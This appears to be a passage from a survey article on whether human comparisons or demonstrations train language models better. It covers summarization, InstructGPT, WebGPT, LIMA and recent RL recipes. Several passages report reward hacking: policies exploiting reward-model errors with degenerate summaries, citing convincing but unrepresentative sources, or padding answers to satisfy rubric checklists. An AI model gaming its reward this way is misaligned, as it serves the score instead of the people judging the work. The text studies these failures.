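The summaries improved with light training against the reward model. As training continued, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

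The KL divergence from the imitation-trained model was 14 and 18 for the two final policies, but about 250 for an extreme policy in this series. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The extreme policy's summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with swearing and pleas for help, though it still conveyed roughly what the post was about.

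Labelers easily recognized that such summaries were bad, but the reward model, which had learned from comparisons of much more ordinary text, scored them incorrectly. The final reward models had milder faults of the same kind. When labelers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other labelers preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

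An automatic measure did worse. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, had long been the standard way to evaluate summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select summaries with high ROUGE scores, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. (The general laws of overoptimization come up later, with tasks that raters can't judge reliably.)

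### The missing baseline

These results don't show that comparing summaries was a better use of the labelers' time than writing them. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, often carelessly, while the labelers made the comparisons. The feedback-trained models also learned from more human work, since they had the labelers' comparisons as well as the same Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed a similar amount of labeler time spent writing high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

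The labelers could probably have written much better demonstrations. When the researchers asked them to improve existing summaries with small edits, other labelers preferred the edited versions 84% of the time.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired experienced annotators to write ideal summaries of Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, about the same rate as for the larger feedback-trained model. If we take both results at face value, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the feedback-trained model would beat the paid writers about 48% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two projects used different raters and posts, but it suggests that a model clearly better than its demonstrators was only about as good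 as a paid writer.

News summaries have a similar problem. In a standard news dataset, Stiennon's labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers examined the 20 of 143 cases where the reference lost by the widest margin. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that freelance writers produced much better summaries than the references in this dataset and one other. Beating a reference summary is therefore weak evidence that a model summarizes better than people can.

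### The same labelers in both jobs

Wu and colleagues wanted a model to summarize whole novels, which were far too long for 2021 models to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

The researchers tested demonstrations against comparisons on passages near the beginning of books, using models with six billion parameters. The same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. The researchers trained three models to imitate about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For the first two, they then collected comparisons of each model's summaries, about as many as the demonstrations it had imitated. They used these to train a reward model and ran a single round of reinforcement learning.

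They also found that a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including the reading, a comparison took 4 minutes and a demonstration took 6.5. But a labeler who had read a passage once could compare three summaries in all three pairings, which reduced the measured time to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Writing several demonstrations after one reading didn't work, because a labeler's second summary of a passage tended to resemble the first.

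The table combines these times with the sizes of the training sets.

| Training data | Labelers' time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | about as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

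The largest mixed set would have beaten the set of 20,000 demonstrations even if a comparison had taken as long as a demonstration, because the two sets have the same number of labels. This is surprising, because Wu and colleagues estimate that a demonstration might carry thousands of times as much information as a comparison. But once the model had trained on 10,000 demonstrations, another 10,000 added little.

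Low cost makes the advantage larger. The time needed for the second 10,000 demonstrations would have paid for about 36,000 comparisons.

The experiment covers only one task, one model size and two sizes of mixed training set, and it has no version without demonstrations. It also doesn't test other ways to use the comparisons, such as best-of-n, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to reinforcement learning. Labelers also judged the finished summaries. If they shared tastes that they expressed more consistently when comparing than when writing, the comparisons would have had an advantage that other readers might not notice.

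Some other details probably make little difference. Labelers usually worked through the opening passages of a book in order, so they knew more of the story than the model did, both when they wrote summaries and when they compared them. For part of the project, the reward model also received summaries with the wrong preceding context, which could only have hurt the feedback-trained models. The researchers chose the best temperature for the imitation-trained models from a range of values, so temperature didn't put those models at a disadvantage.

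### Later tests with fixed budgets

Experiments since then have changed at least one important part of this design.

Scheurer and colleagues came closest. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, the same annotator wrote an ideal summary, compared two machine-written summaries and wrote a critique of a third. The demonstrations were numerous and good, but imitating them worked surprisingly poorly. After training on all 5,000, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, beat the annotators' summaries only 28.9% of the time. When it was trained instead on 5,000 unedited summaries by an instruction-tuned model, it beat them 27.3% of the time, so the better demonstrations made hardly any difference.

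The researchers got more from the comparisons, which they used to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters. It picked the best of 64 summaries by the instruction-tuned model, and its choices beat the output of every fine-tuned model in the study. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because the summaries came from a different model, which outsiders couldn't fine-tune. The fine-tuned models also sampled at a temperature of 1, although Stiennon and colleagues had found that much lower temperatures work better for this task. And generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of compute once a model is in use.

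The researchers also report results for the same policy with and without a reward model. They had an existing model rewrite its summaries in response to the annotators' criticisms, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the rewritten versions. This model won 31.3% of the time against the annotators' summaries. When the reward model chose the best of 64 samples, it won 50.8% of the time, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation. Using a reward model trained on five thousand comparisons therefore raised the model's summaries from well below the annotators' level to roughly equal with it.

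In their summarization experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues used the Reddit users' demonstrations and the comparisons by Stiennon's labelers, so their result has the same flaw as the original. They found that large models could learn to summarize from comparisons alone if they had enough of them, but the smallest models learned almost nothing this way.

### Why comparisons helped models that wrote worse than people

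Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and those by Wu and colleagues' models. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labelers'. It mixed up characters, listed events without connecting them, and in one summary of Barack Obama's memoir didn't mention that he had been president.

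On the passages, comparisons were more useful than further demonstrations. On whole books, the largest feedback-trained models clearly beat imitation-trained models of the same size, though the feedback-trained models had trained on considerably more data. These results suggest that comparisons can help even where people cannot recognize better work than they can produce.

Wu and colleagues' result is somewhat less puzzling than it seems, because they measured the gap from human performance on whole books but the value of each label on short passages. A model that summarizes novels poorly may still summarize a single page fairly well. But Scheurer and colleagues also found, using short posts, that annotators' comparisons helped more than their demonstrations, even though the annotators wrote far better summaries than the imitation-trained model.

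The worked model from earlier explains how this can happen. If a large gap remains between the model and its demonstrators after 10,000 demonstrations, another 10,000 may not close much of it. Raters only have to rank the model's own summaries, and a rater who would never confuse two characters can easily reject a summary that does. Why a model keeps making mistakes that never appear in its demonstrations is a separate question, which some of the rival explanations for the success of feedback address.

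The book experiment therefore supports the claim that comparisons are easier in the sense of being cheaper to collect, though low cost explains only part of their advantage. It is evidence against the claim that people must judge summaries more accurately than they write them. The model wasn't writing summaries better than the labelers' own, so the labelers didn't need to recognize such summaries. They did need to judge the model's summaries better than chance, and the agreement rates from the Reddit project suggest that people can do that. The Reddit result shows that raters can recognize summaries better than the demonstrators', but not that they can recognize summaries better than their own. Neither project directly tested whether judging is simpler for a model to learn.

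The time savings may not carry over to other tasks. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Wu's labelers took less time to read a passage and summarize it. The annotators were already reading so carefully that also marking the good and bad parts of both answers added only 9% to the time.

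People also remain ahead of models in some parts of summarization. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, human evaluators rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the GPT and Claude summaries for coherence. With newly written human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

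A single overall comparison can hide this difference, because a rater may choose the smoother summary without noticing what it leaves out. Good new demonstrations might still help such models write more faithful and informative summaries, if the models can learn to imitate them.

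## Evidence from instruction following and question answering

Chatbot users ask for poems, recipes, code and medical advice, and no single labeler can write an expert answer to all of these. Results on such mixed requests are less consistent than those on summaries, partly because few experiments changed only one thing at a time.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, choosing people who had passed a screening test. These contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked the models' outputs and carried out the main evaluations. This avoided a flaw of the Reddit experiment, where the writers and the judges were different people.

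The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and labelers preferred the feedback-trained models, called InstructGPT, across these sizes. Overall, labelers ranked InstructGPT highest, followed by the imitation-trained models, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest imitation-trained model 73% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a plain GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters.

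The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of outputs. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of that data, agreed with each other on 77%. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, so the model had learned more than the original labelers' particular tastes.

However, the experiment doesn't show that ranking outputs was a better use of the labelers' time than writing more demonstrations. The feedback-trained models learned from all the demonstrations plus 33,000 rankings of four to nine outputs each, which amount to at least roughly 200,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train an imitation model on the extra demonstrations that labelers could have written in the time they spent ranking.

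The stages also used different prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers and others from the labelers.

| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11% |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% |

The main test also used customers' prompts, so the later stages gave the models far more practice on the kind of request in the test. The median demonstration for labelers' prompts was only 18 tokens long, while nearly half of the customers' requests were for writing such as stories and advertisements. A few thousand demonstrations on customers' requests might have closed part of the gap.

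Human rankings helped improve the imitation baseline too. The researchers trained the imitation models for 16 passes through the demonstrations and picked the final version using the reward model, which was trained on those rankings. Loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

InstructGPT also learned at least one of its raters' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the variables involved. The researchers suspect their own instructions caused this, because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. More comparisons under the same instructions wouldn't have removed this bias.

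### Graded tasks and right-or-wrong tasks

A year earlier, Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had asked on which tasks a model learns something from comparisons that it doesn't learn from good examples. They trained some models to imitate the good outputs in a dataset and others to score outputs using pairs of better and worse ones. They then tested how well each model picked the better output, taking an imitation-trained model's pick to be the output it gave the higher probability.

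The models that learned from ranked pairs did much better than the imitation models on tasks with degrees of quality, such as choosing between summaries or deciding which of two situations is more pleasant. They did little better on right-or-wrong tasks, such as recognizing code that passes its tests, predicting the last word of a passage and answering most kinds of ethical question.

This pattern fits the second step of the common argument, that comparisons can carry information about outputs that are better than the demonstrations. A correct program already gets the top score on a pass-or-fail test, so a rater who prefers it to a broken one adds little information. Summaries of the beach post vary in quality by degrees. Imitating a decent one doesn't teach a model whether leaving out the festival is worse than leaving out the bicycles, but comparisons can. In the Reddit experiment, too,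 comparisons taught the reward model things about good summaries that imitation missed.

The experiment measured how well models recognize good outputs, though, not how good a policy becomes after training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers has since brought large improvements on the kind of right-or-wrong task where Askell and colleagues found little benefit. The two findings are compatible because a policy can improve at writing code when a program grades its attempts by running tests, and no model has to learn to recognize correct code. Askell and colleagues also contrast their result with work on school mathematics, in which models that had learned to recognize correct solutions helped when training data was scarce.

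### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence from this period that comparisons can train a model to outperform competent demonstrators. They taught GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum, such as why some words count as "bad", by searching the web in a text-only browser. Contractors, most of whom had a university degree, gave about 6,000 demonstrations of researching and answering questions in the same browser. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons of the models' answers. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10.

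The model had to quote its sources so that labelers could compare answers without researching every claim, which would have taken much longer. Labelers checked whether the sources or common knowledge supported each answer, and whether the answer was useful and coherent. They agreed on 73% of pairs. However, this method rewards a model for finding convincing sources even if they don't fairly represent the evidence, and Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this. They also found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle made-up claims.

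The results below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. The best-of-64 answers came from the imitation-trained model.

| Answers by | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Imitation | 68% |
| Best-of-64 | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

The win over the demonstrators is small, but it is more informative than a win over Reddit users because the demonstrators were paid and followed instructions similar to the raters'. If we apply the Bradley–Terry model to these figures, imitation alone would have won about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators, and reinforcement learning about 45%. On this rough estimate, most of the improvement from comparisons closed the gap with the demonstrators, and only best-of-64 beat them.

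Best-of-64 lets the model visit many more websites, and the reward model can then choose among the finished answers. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation-trained and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit its mistakes.

Nakano and colleagues also found that much of the original gap between imitation and reinforcement learning disappeared once they tuned the number of training passes and the sampling temperature for the imitation-trained model. Tuning only the feedback-trained model will therefore make feedback look more valuable than it is.

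Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much the model would have improved if contractors had spent the comparison hours writing demonstrations instead. The reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons, which took about 2,700 hours, enough time to write another 10,700 demonstrations. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the policy's reward model score by about 0.13 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If that trend had continued, the model with the additional demonstrations would have beaten the original about 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning did only slightly better, at 58%. Best-of-64 did much better, at 68%, but it requires generating 64 answers to every question.

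This fits the earlier result on books, where comparisons also beat further demonstrations. But a WebGPT comparison took two thirds as long as a demonstration, so each comparison saved only a modest amount of time.

### LIMA and the case for a few good demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen answers, with no preference training. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

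Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough, and preference feedback should add little.

The win over text-davinci-003 is weak evidence for this, because the two systems started from different pretrained models and the 65% includes ties. A cleaner test compared LIMA with the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples from the Alpaca dataset. Crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers, so 1,000 good demonstrations can beat 52,000 worse ones. InstructGPT's developers had similarly found that their 13,000 demonstrations worked better than about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. Neither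 result shows what training on human comparisons would have added to the better model.

LIMA also relied on existing human judgments. Of its 1,000 demonstrations, 400 were top-scoring answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 150 came from highly upvoted Reddit posts. Voters had in effect already compared the answers, so this is a case of filtered imitation.

To test how much the selection mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers. Its average rating from ChatGPT was half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 6, when the answers were unfiltered. The filters also removed short answers and answers in the first person, so the difference can't be attributed to the votes alone.

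As with InstructGPT and WebGPT, the version of LIMA with the lowest imitation loss didn't reliably write the best answers, so Zhou and colleagues also chose a version by hand after looking at answers to 50 other prompts. Even the strongest results for imitation therefore depended on somebody judging what the model wrote.

The researchers closely checked 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half of them excellent, but 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA also responded unsafely to four of ten prompts with malicious intent, after training on just 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. More such examples might have helped, but demonstrators have to guess in advance which mistakes need an example, while raters can reject the mistakes the model actually makes.

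Raghavendra and colleagues later found that demonstrations alone did best only below about 1,000 examples, which suggests that LIMA used a number of examples at which imitation is strongest. Meta's Llama 2 developers also decided that a small set of good demonstrations beats a large set of poor ones, and they reported further improvement from training on comparisons afterwards.

### A recent recipe, stage by stage

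Few developers publish what each stage of training adds. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does so for a complete training recipe from Amazon that uses no new human labels. The recipe starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters. The model first imitates nine million examples from public datasets and then goes through seven stages of reinforcement learning. For each reinforcement learning stage, the table shows scores, in percent, on one test the stage was meant to improve.

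| Stage | Judge during training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Graduate-level science questions | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Programs that run tests | Programming contests | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a language model | Instructions over several turns | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | Programs that check the result | Tasks with many tools | 35.0 | 42.8 |
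| Coding agent | Programs that run tests | Fixing real software | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | A language model with the reference answer | Hard-to-find facts | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Only the reasoning stage started from the imitation-trained model, so each of the other rows shows what a stage added to the one before it. Scores on competition mathematics fell by nearly three points after the reasoning stage, though Chang and colleagues consider this within the test's noise.

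Before any reinforcement learning, imitation had already made the model better than the official release built on the same pretrained model at competition mathematics and at following single instructions, even though that release had been through reinforcement learning. But many of the demonstrations came from models such as DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason using feedback from automatic checkers. As with the weak teachers described earlier, imitation passed on skills that came from feedback given to the teacher.

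Chang and colleagues' use of nine million examples doesn't refute LIMA, because they wanted their model to do long mathematical reasoning and use tools, which LIMA didn't try to teach. Scores on held-out tests also stopped improving within the first pass through the data.

With an accurate judge, the coding stage raised the share of problems the model solved on its first try by 7.3 points, but raised the share it solved at least once in eight tries by only 2.3 points. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The demonstrator who kept the better of her two summaries improved in the same way.

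The RLHF stage is the most relevant here, though no person compared answers for it. An open reward model with eight billion parameters scored the policy's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the final test. Creative writing improved, and the score on difficult general prompts rose from 83.1 to 89.1. Some of this improvement could reflect preferences shared by the reward model and Claude. The final model still scored below the official release in creative writing (53.0 against 60.3).

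Chang and colleagues found that, on prompts with complicated instructions, this reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met all the conditions. With a more varied set of prompts, the scores rose slowly while the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. The researchers settled on simpler prompts and put the stage last, to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

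The choice of criteria also affected the length of answers. In the instruction-following stage, a *rubric*, or checklist, set out what each answer had to do. When the developers added desirable but optional items, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many items as possible. Its answers became shorter when the rubric contained only the necessary items.

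### A model that judges its own stories

In Rufus-Air, one model judged another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, Qwen3-4B, both to respond and to judge, which comes close to testing whether a model can judge better than it performs. Qwen3-4B had already learned to follow instructions, so the results show gains over a finished small assistant rather than over a model trained only by imitation.

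For each prompt, the policy writes several stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion from a rubric. A story's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Every 100 training steps the program adds a criterion, which gets half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. Suppose there are eight stories and three criteria, and one story beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion, but only three and four of them on the older criteria. Its reward is

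$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.68$$

Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain wasn't limited to evaluations by language models. With GPT-5.2 as the judge on one writing benchmark, the rate was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for a method that scored each story against a fixed rubric. Under the fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the stories did not consistently improve. On a second benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, while the original model scored 77.0. The new method also improved answers to health questions by 14.6% on HealthBench.

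Motwani and colleagues attribute this to a *generation–verification gap*, which they define precisely. A model has such a gap if, for some number of samples $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\text{chosen}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(y)\big] > 0$$

where $Q$ is quality, $y$ is a single output, and $y_{\text{chosen}}$ is the output that the model itself picks from $n$ of its own. "Easier" here means more accurate, but in a very weak sense. The left side is the gain from best-of-n, which in the earlier worked model was $r\,s\,m_n$, so the gap exists whenever the model ranks its own outputs better than chance. A bad writer who is a slightly less than hopeless critic would qualify.

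In the tests, the gap appeared with two samples and grew as $n$ increased, as the formula predicts. It was also larger for the eight-billion-parameter model than for the four-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have been better at judging stories, or its stories may have varied more, since the gap depends on both.

The training result is more informative than the gap, because the frozen judge kept giving useful rewards even after the policy was writing better stories than the judge normally would. If quality follows a bell curve, as in the worked model, a win rate of 74% means that the average story improved by about 0.9 $s$. Roughly 18% of the original model's stories would be at least that good. The judge could therefore recognize stories that were better than those the model usually wrote, though not necessarily better than any it could write.

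## Other reasons feedback may beat supervised fine-tuning

Switching from supervised fine-tuning to training on feedback changes several things at once. The model learns from its own text, it learns from bad outputs as well as good ones, and its training objective is different. Any of these changes could improve the model even if people are no better at judging outputs than at writing them.

### Practice with its own mistakes

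Imitation trains a model only on demonstrators' text, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias* and worry that one mistake leads to more.

Take a car that learned to drive from recordings of a careful driver. In each second it has a 0.1% chance of drifting out of its lane, and no recording shows how to get back. If it always returned within a second anyway, it would spend about 0.1 seconds of a 100-second drive outside the lane. If it never returns, the average is 4.9 seconds, and 18.8 seconds for a 200-second drive. Doubling the length almost quadruples the error. In general, if a policy makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations, then over $T$ steps in its own situations

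$$T\epsilon \;\le\; \text{total error} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

DAgger can fix this. The learner acts, an expert records what she would have done at each moment, and the learner trains on those records. When single mistakes are easy to undo, the error then grows only in proportion to $T$, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The expert's records are demonstrations, so DAgger gets this benefit without comparisons.

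The evidence for text is mixed. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia and measured its errors against a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Total error grew almost with the square of the length. Compounding increased errors by 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, and by 39% when it sampled at temperature 1. But *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that the damage was limited and didn't grow with the length of the preceding text, apparently because language models can recover from their mistakes.

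The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a simpler version of the argument. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 1,000-token answers contain no error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this calculation is exact only if errors are independent, and they aren't when a model can look back at what it has written.

Foster and colleagues also prove that errors needn't compound in imitation. If the model can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, training with the usual logarithmic loss gives a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as tasks get longer, as long as the total reward at stake stays the same. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and the game Beam Rider, imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

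Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where the model can't represent the demonstrator in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best the model could do is a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the demonstrator's distribution, ordinary imitation can end up at a squared distance of roughly $\epsilon^2 H$, up to a maximum, where $H$ is the number of tokens. The robot that couldn't stack blocks as fast as its teacher had this kind of problem. Interactive methods that add up a loss over single steps, such as DAgger, have the same limitation, so they don't fully solve the problem.

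Newer models still show some of the original problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, and planted wrong totals among their earlier answers. The more wrong totals there were, the more often a model erred at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reinforcement learning may have caused this, but these models also work through each turn afresh, without access to their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier history also helped models without such training.

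*On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), gives the clearest evidence that language models benefit from practice on their own text. Small student models wrote their own outputs, and a larger teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. Averaged over student sizes, the students improved 2.1 times as much in summarization as students trained by standard distillation methods, and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The training used no comparisons between outputs, but it needed a teacher that could do the task and label every token, which would be very tedious for a person. People can correct a model's own outputs with less effort by comparing them.

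### Learning what not to do

Demonstrations show a model only what it should do. Imitation lowers the probability of everything else, but it doesn't single out the mistakes the model is likely to make. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 50%, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong one 30%. Training on the first answer takes probability from the other correct answer as well as the wrong one. If a judge instead rejects the wrong answer, and training divides its 30% between the correct answers in proportion to their probabilities, they rise to about 71% and 29%.

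Goldberg's (2023) essay on why language models need reinforcement learning gives a theoretical version of this point. A careless demonstrator can leave a learner with a false rule by omitting the examples that would disprove it. A learner that can try out its own answers and gets truthful responses can discover the error.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested the effect on multiple-choice questions in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* During a critical phase of training, each wrong answer improved accuracy much more than each correct one, especially when the wrong answer was nearly right. Training on correct answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. This could partly explain why the model that summarized novels kept mixing up characters, a mistake its demonstrations would rarely have contained.

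In mathematics, an automatic checker can separate correct solutions from wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used one to train Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, only on its own wrong solutions, making each one less likely. The model then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses both correct and wrong solutions. Training only on correct solutions didn't improve this model. It did improve the first-try accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that model then did worse than the original when each had more than eight tries per problem, because its solutions had become too similar. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions doubled the efficiency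 of the training data, while a method that also used incorrect steps increased it eightfold.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found much less need for wrong answers in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Their method repeatedly sampled solutions and trained only on those that a checker accepted. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics tests from 23.6% to 56.1%, while GRPO reached 56.3%. With a small Llama model, the scores were 27.6% and 28.4% respectively. Training on problems where every attempt had failed could even hurt performance. For first-try accuracy, training only on correct answers can work almost as well as training on both correct and wrong ones, though it still needs a judge to identify the correct ones.

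Research on training with preference pairs raises a similar objection. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that better preferred answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. If so, a set of comparisons works mainly as a set of good demonstrations. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) go further in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, arguing from theory that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data.

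### Answers the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, gave another explanation in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg's essay develops it. A demonstrator doesn't know which facts the model has learned. If she writes a correct answer that the model doesn't know, imitating her answer can teach the model to make answers up.

Suppose a demonstrator answers two questions, the capital of Australia and the year a village library opened. The model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 95%. It has no information about the library, so it gives the demonstrator's answer, 1911, a probability of 1%. The imitation loss is 0.05 on the first question and 4.6 on the second, so the library question influences training far more. The model may just memorize 1911, but if it generalizes, it learns to state a year confidently when asked about an obscure building.

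Now suppose the model writes its own answers, and a rater scores each one 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is "I don't know" and −1 if it is wrong. The rater can do this without knowing which facts the model has learned. Answering the Australia question scores 0.90 on average and guessing about the library scores −0.98, so the model does best by answering the first and saying "I don't know" to the second. If a wrong answer scored −3 instead, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

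She does need to know the right answer or be able to look it up. If she gives 1 to any plausible year, guessing is the best policy again. But the mechanism doesn't require people to be better at judging answers than at writing them, because the demonstrator who wrote 1911 could have checked the model's answer just as well.

Goldberg concludes that truthful answers to such questions require reinforcement learning, in a broad sense that includes any training on an external score. That seems too strong, because a developer could ask the model each question twenty times, compare its answers with an answer key, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for each question it usually gets wrong. This is still supervised fine-tuning, though the answer key supplies a kind of feedback and the developer has to repeat the test for every new model. Goldberg concedes that reinforcement learning can't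 reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some demonstrations may have to come first, and that either method might teach a model to say it too often.

The experimental evidence is thin. In the InstructGPT experiments, the feedback-trained models made things up more often than the imitation-trained ones on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. This shows that ordinary preference feedback doesn't reliably reduce fabrication, though these tasks differ somewhat from the problem Schulman described because the models were given the facts.

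A small model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers copies the limits of ChatGPT's knowledge, which differ from its own. The small model may learn to make up facts where ChatGPT knew the real ones, and to decline questions that it could have answered.

### Covering every demonstration or concentrating on some

Imitation minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrators' outputs and heavily penalizes a model for making any of them improbable. The *reverse* KL divergence averages over the model's outputs and penalizes it for writing things the demonstrators wouldn't. The choice between them matters only when the model can't match the demonstrators exactly, because an exact match makes both zero.

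Suppose 48% of the demonstrated summaries are brief, 48% are detailed, and 4% are muddled. A small model can't keep the two styles apart, so it has two options:

| | Brief | Detailed | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover both styles | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Mostly brief | 95% | 1% | 4% | 1.53 | 0.61 |

Forward KL is lower for a model that muddles half its summaries than for one that almost never includes detail, while reverse KL is lower for the second. RLHF uses a reverse KL penalty, and optimizing the reward tends to concentrate the policy's probability on even fewer outputs.

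When Agarwal and colleagues switched from forward to reverse KL in their distillation experiments, the students' outputs became less varied and often better, particularly at temperature 1. The differences shrank at lower temperatures, so a developer can get some of this benefit by lowering the sampling temperature instead of changing the training. The best divergence also depended on the task.

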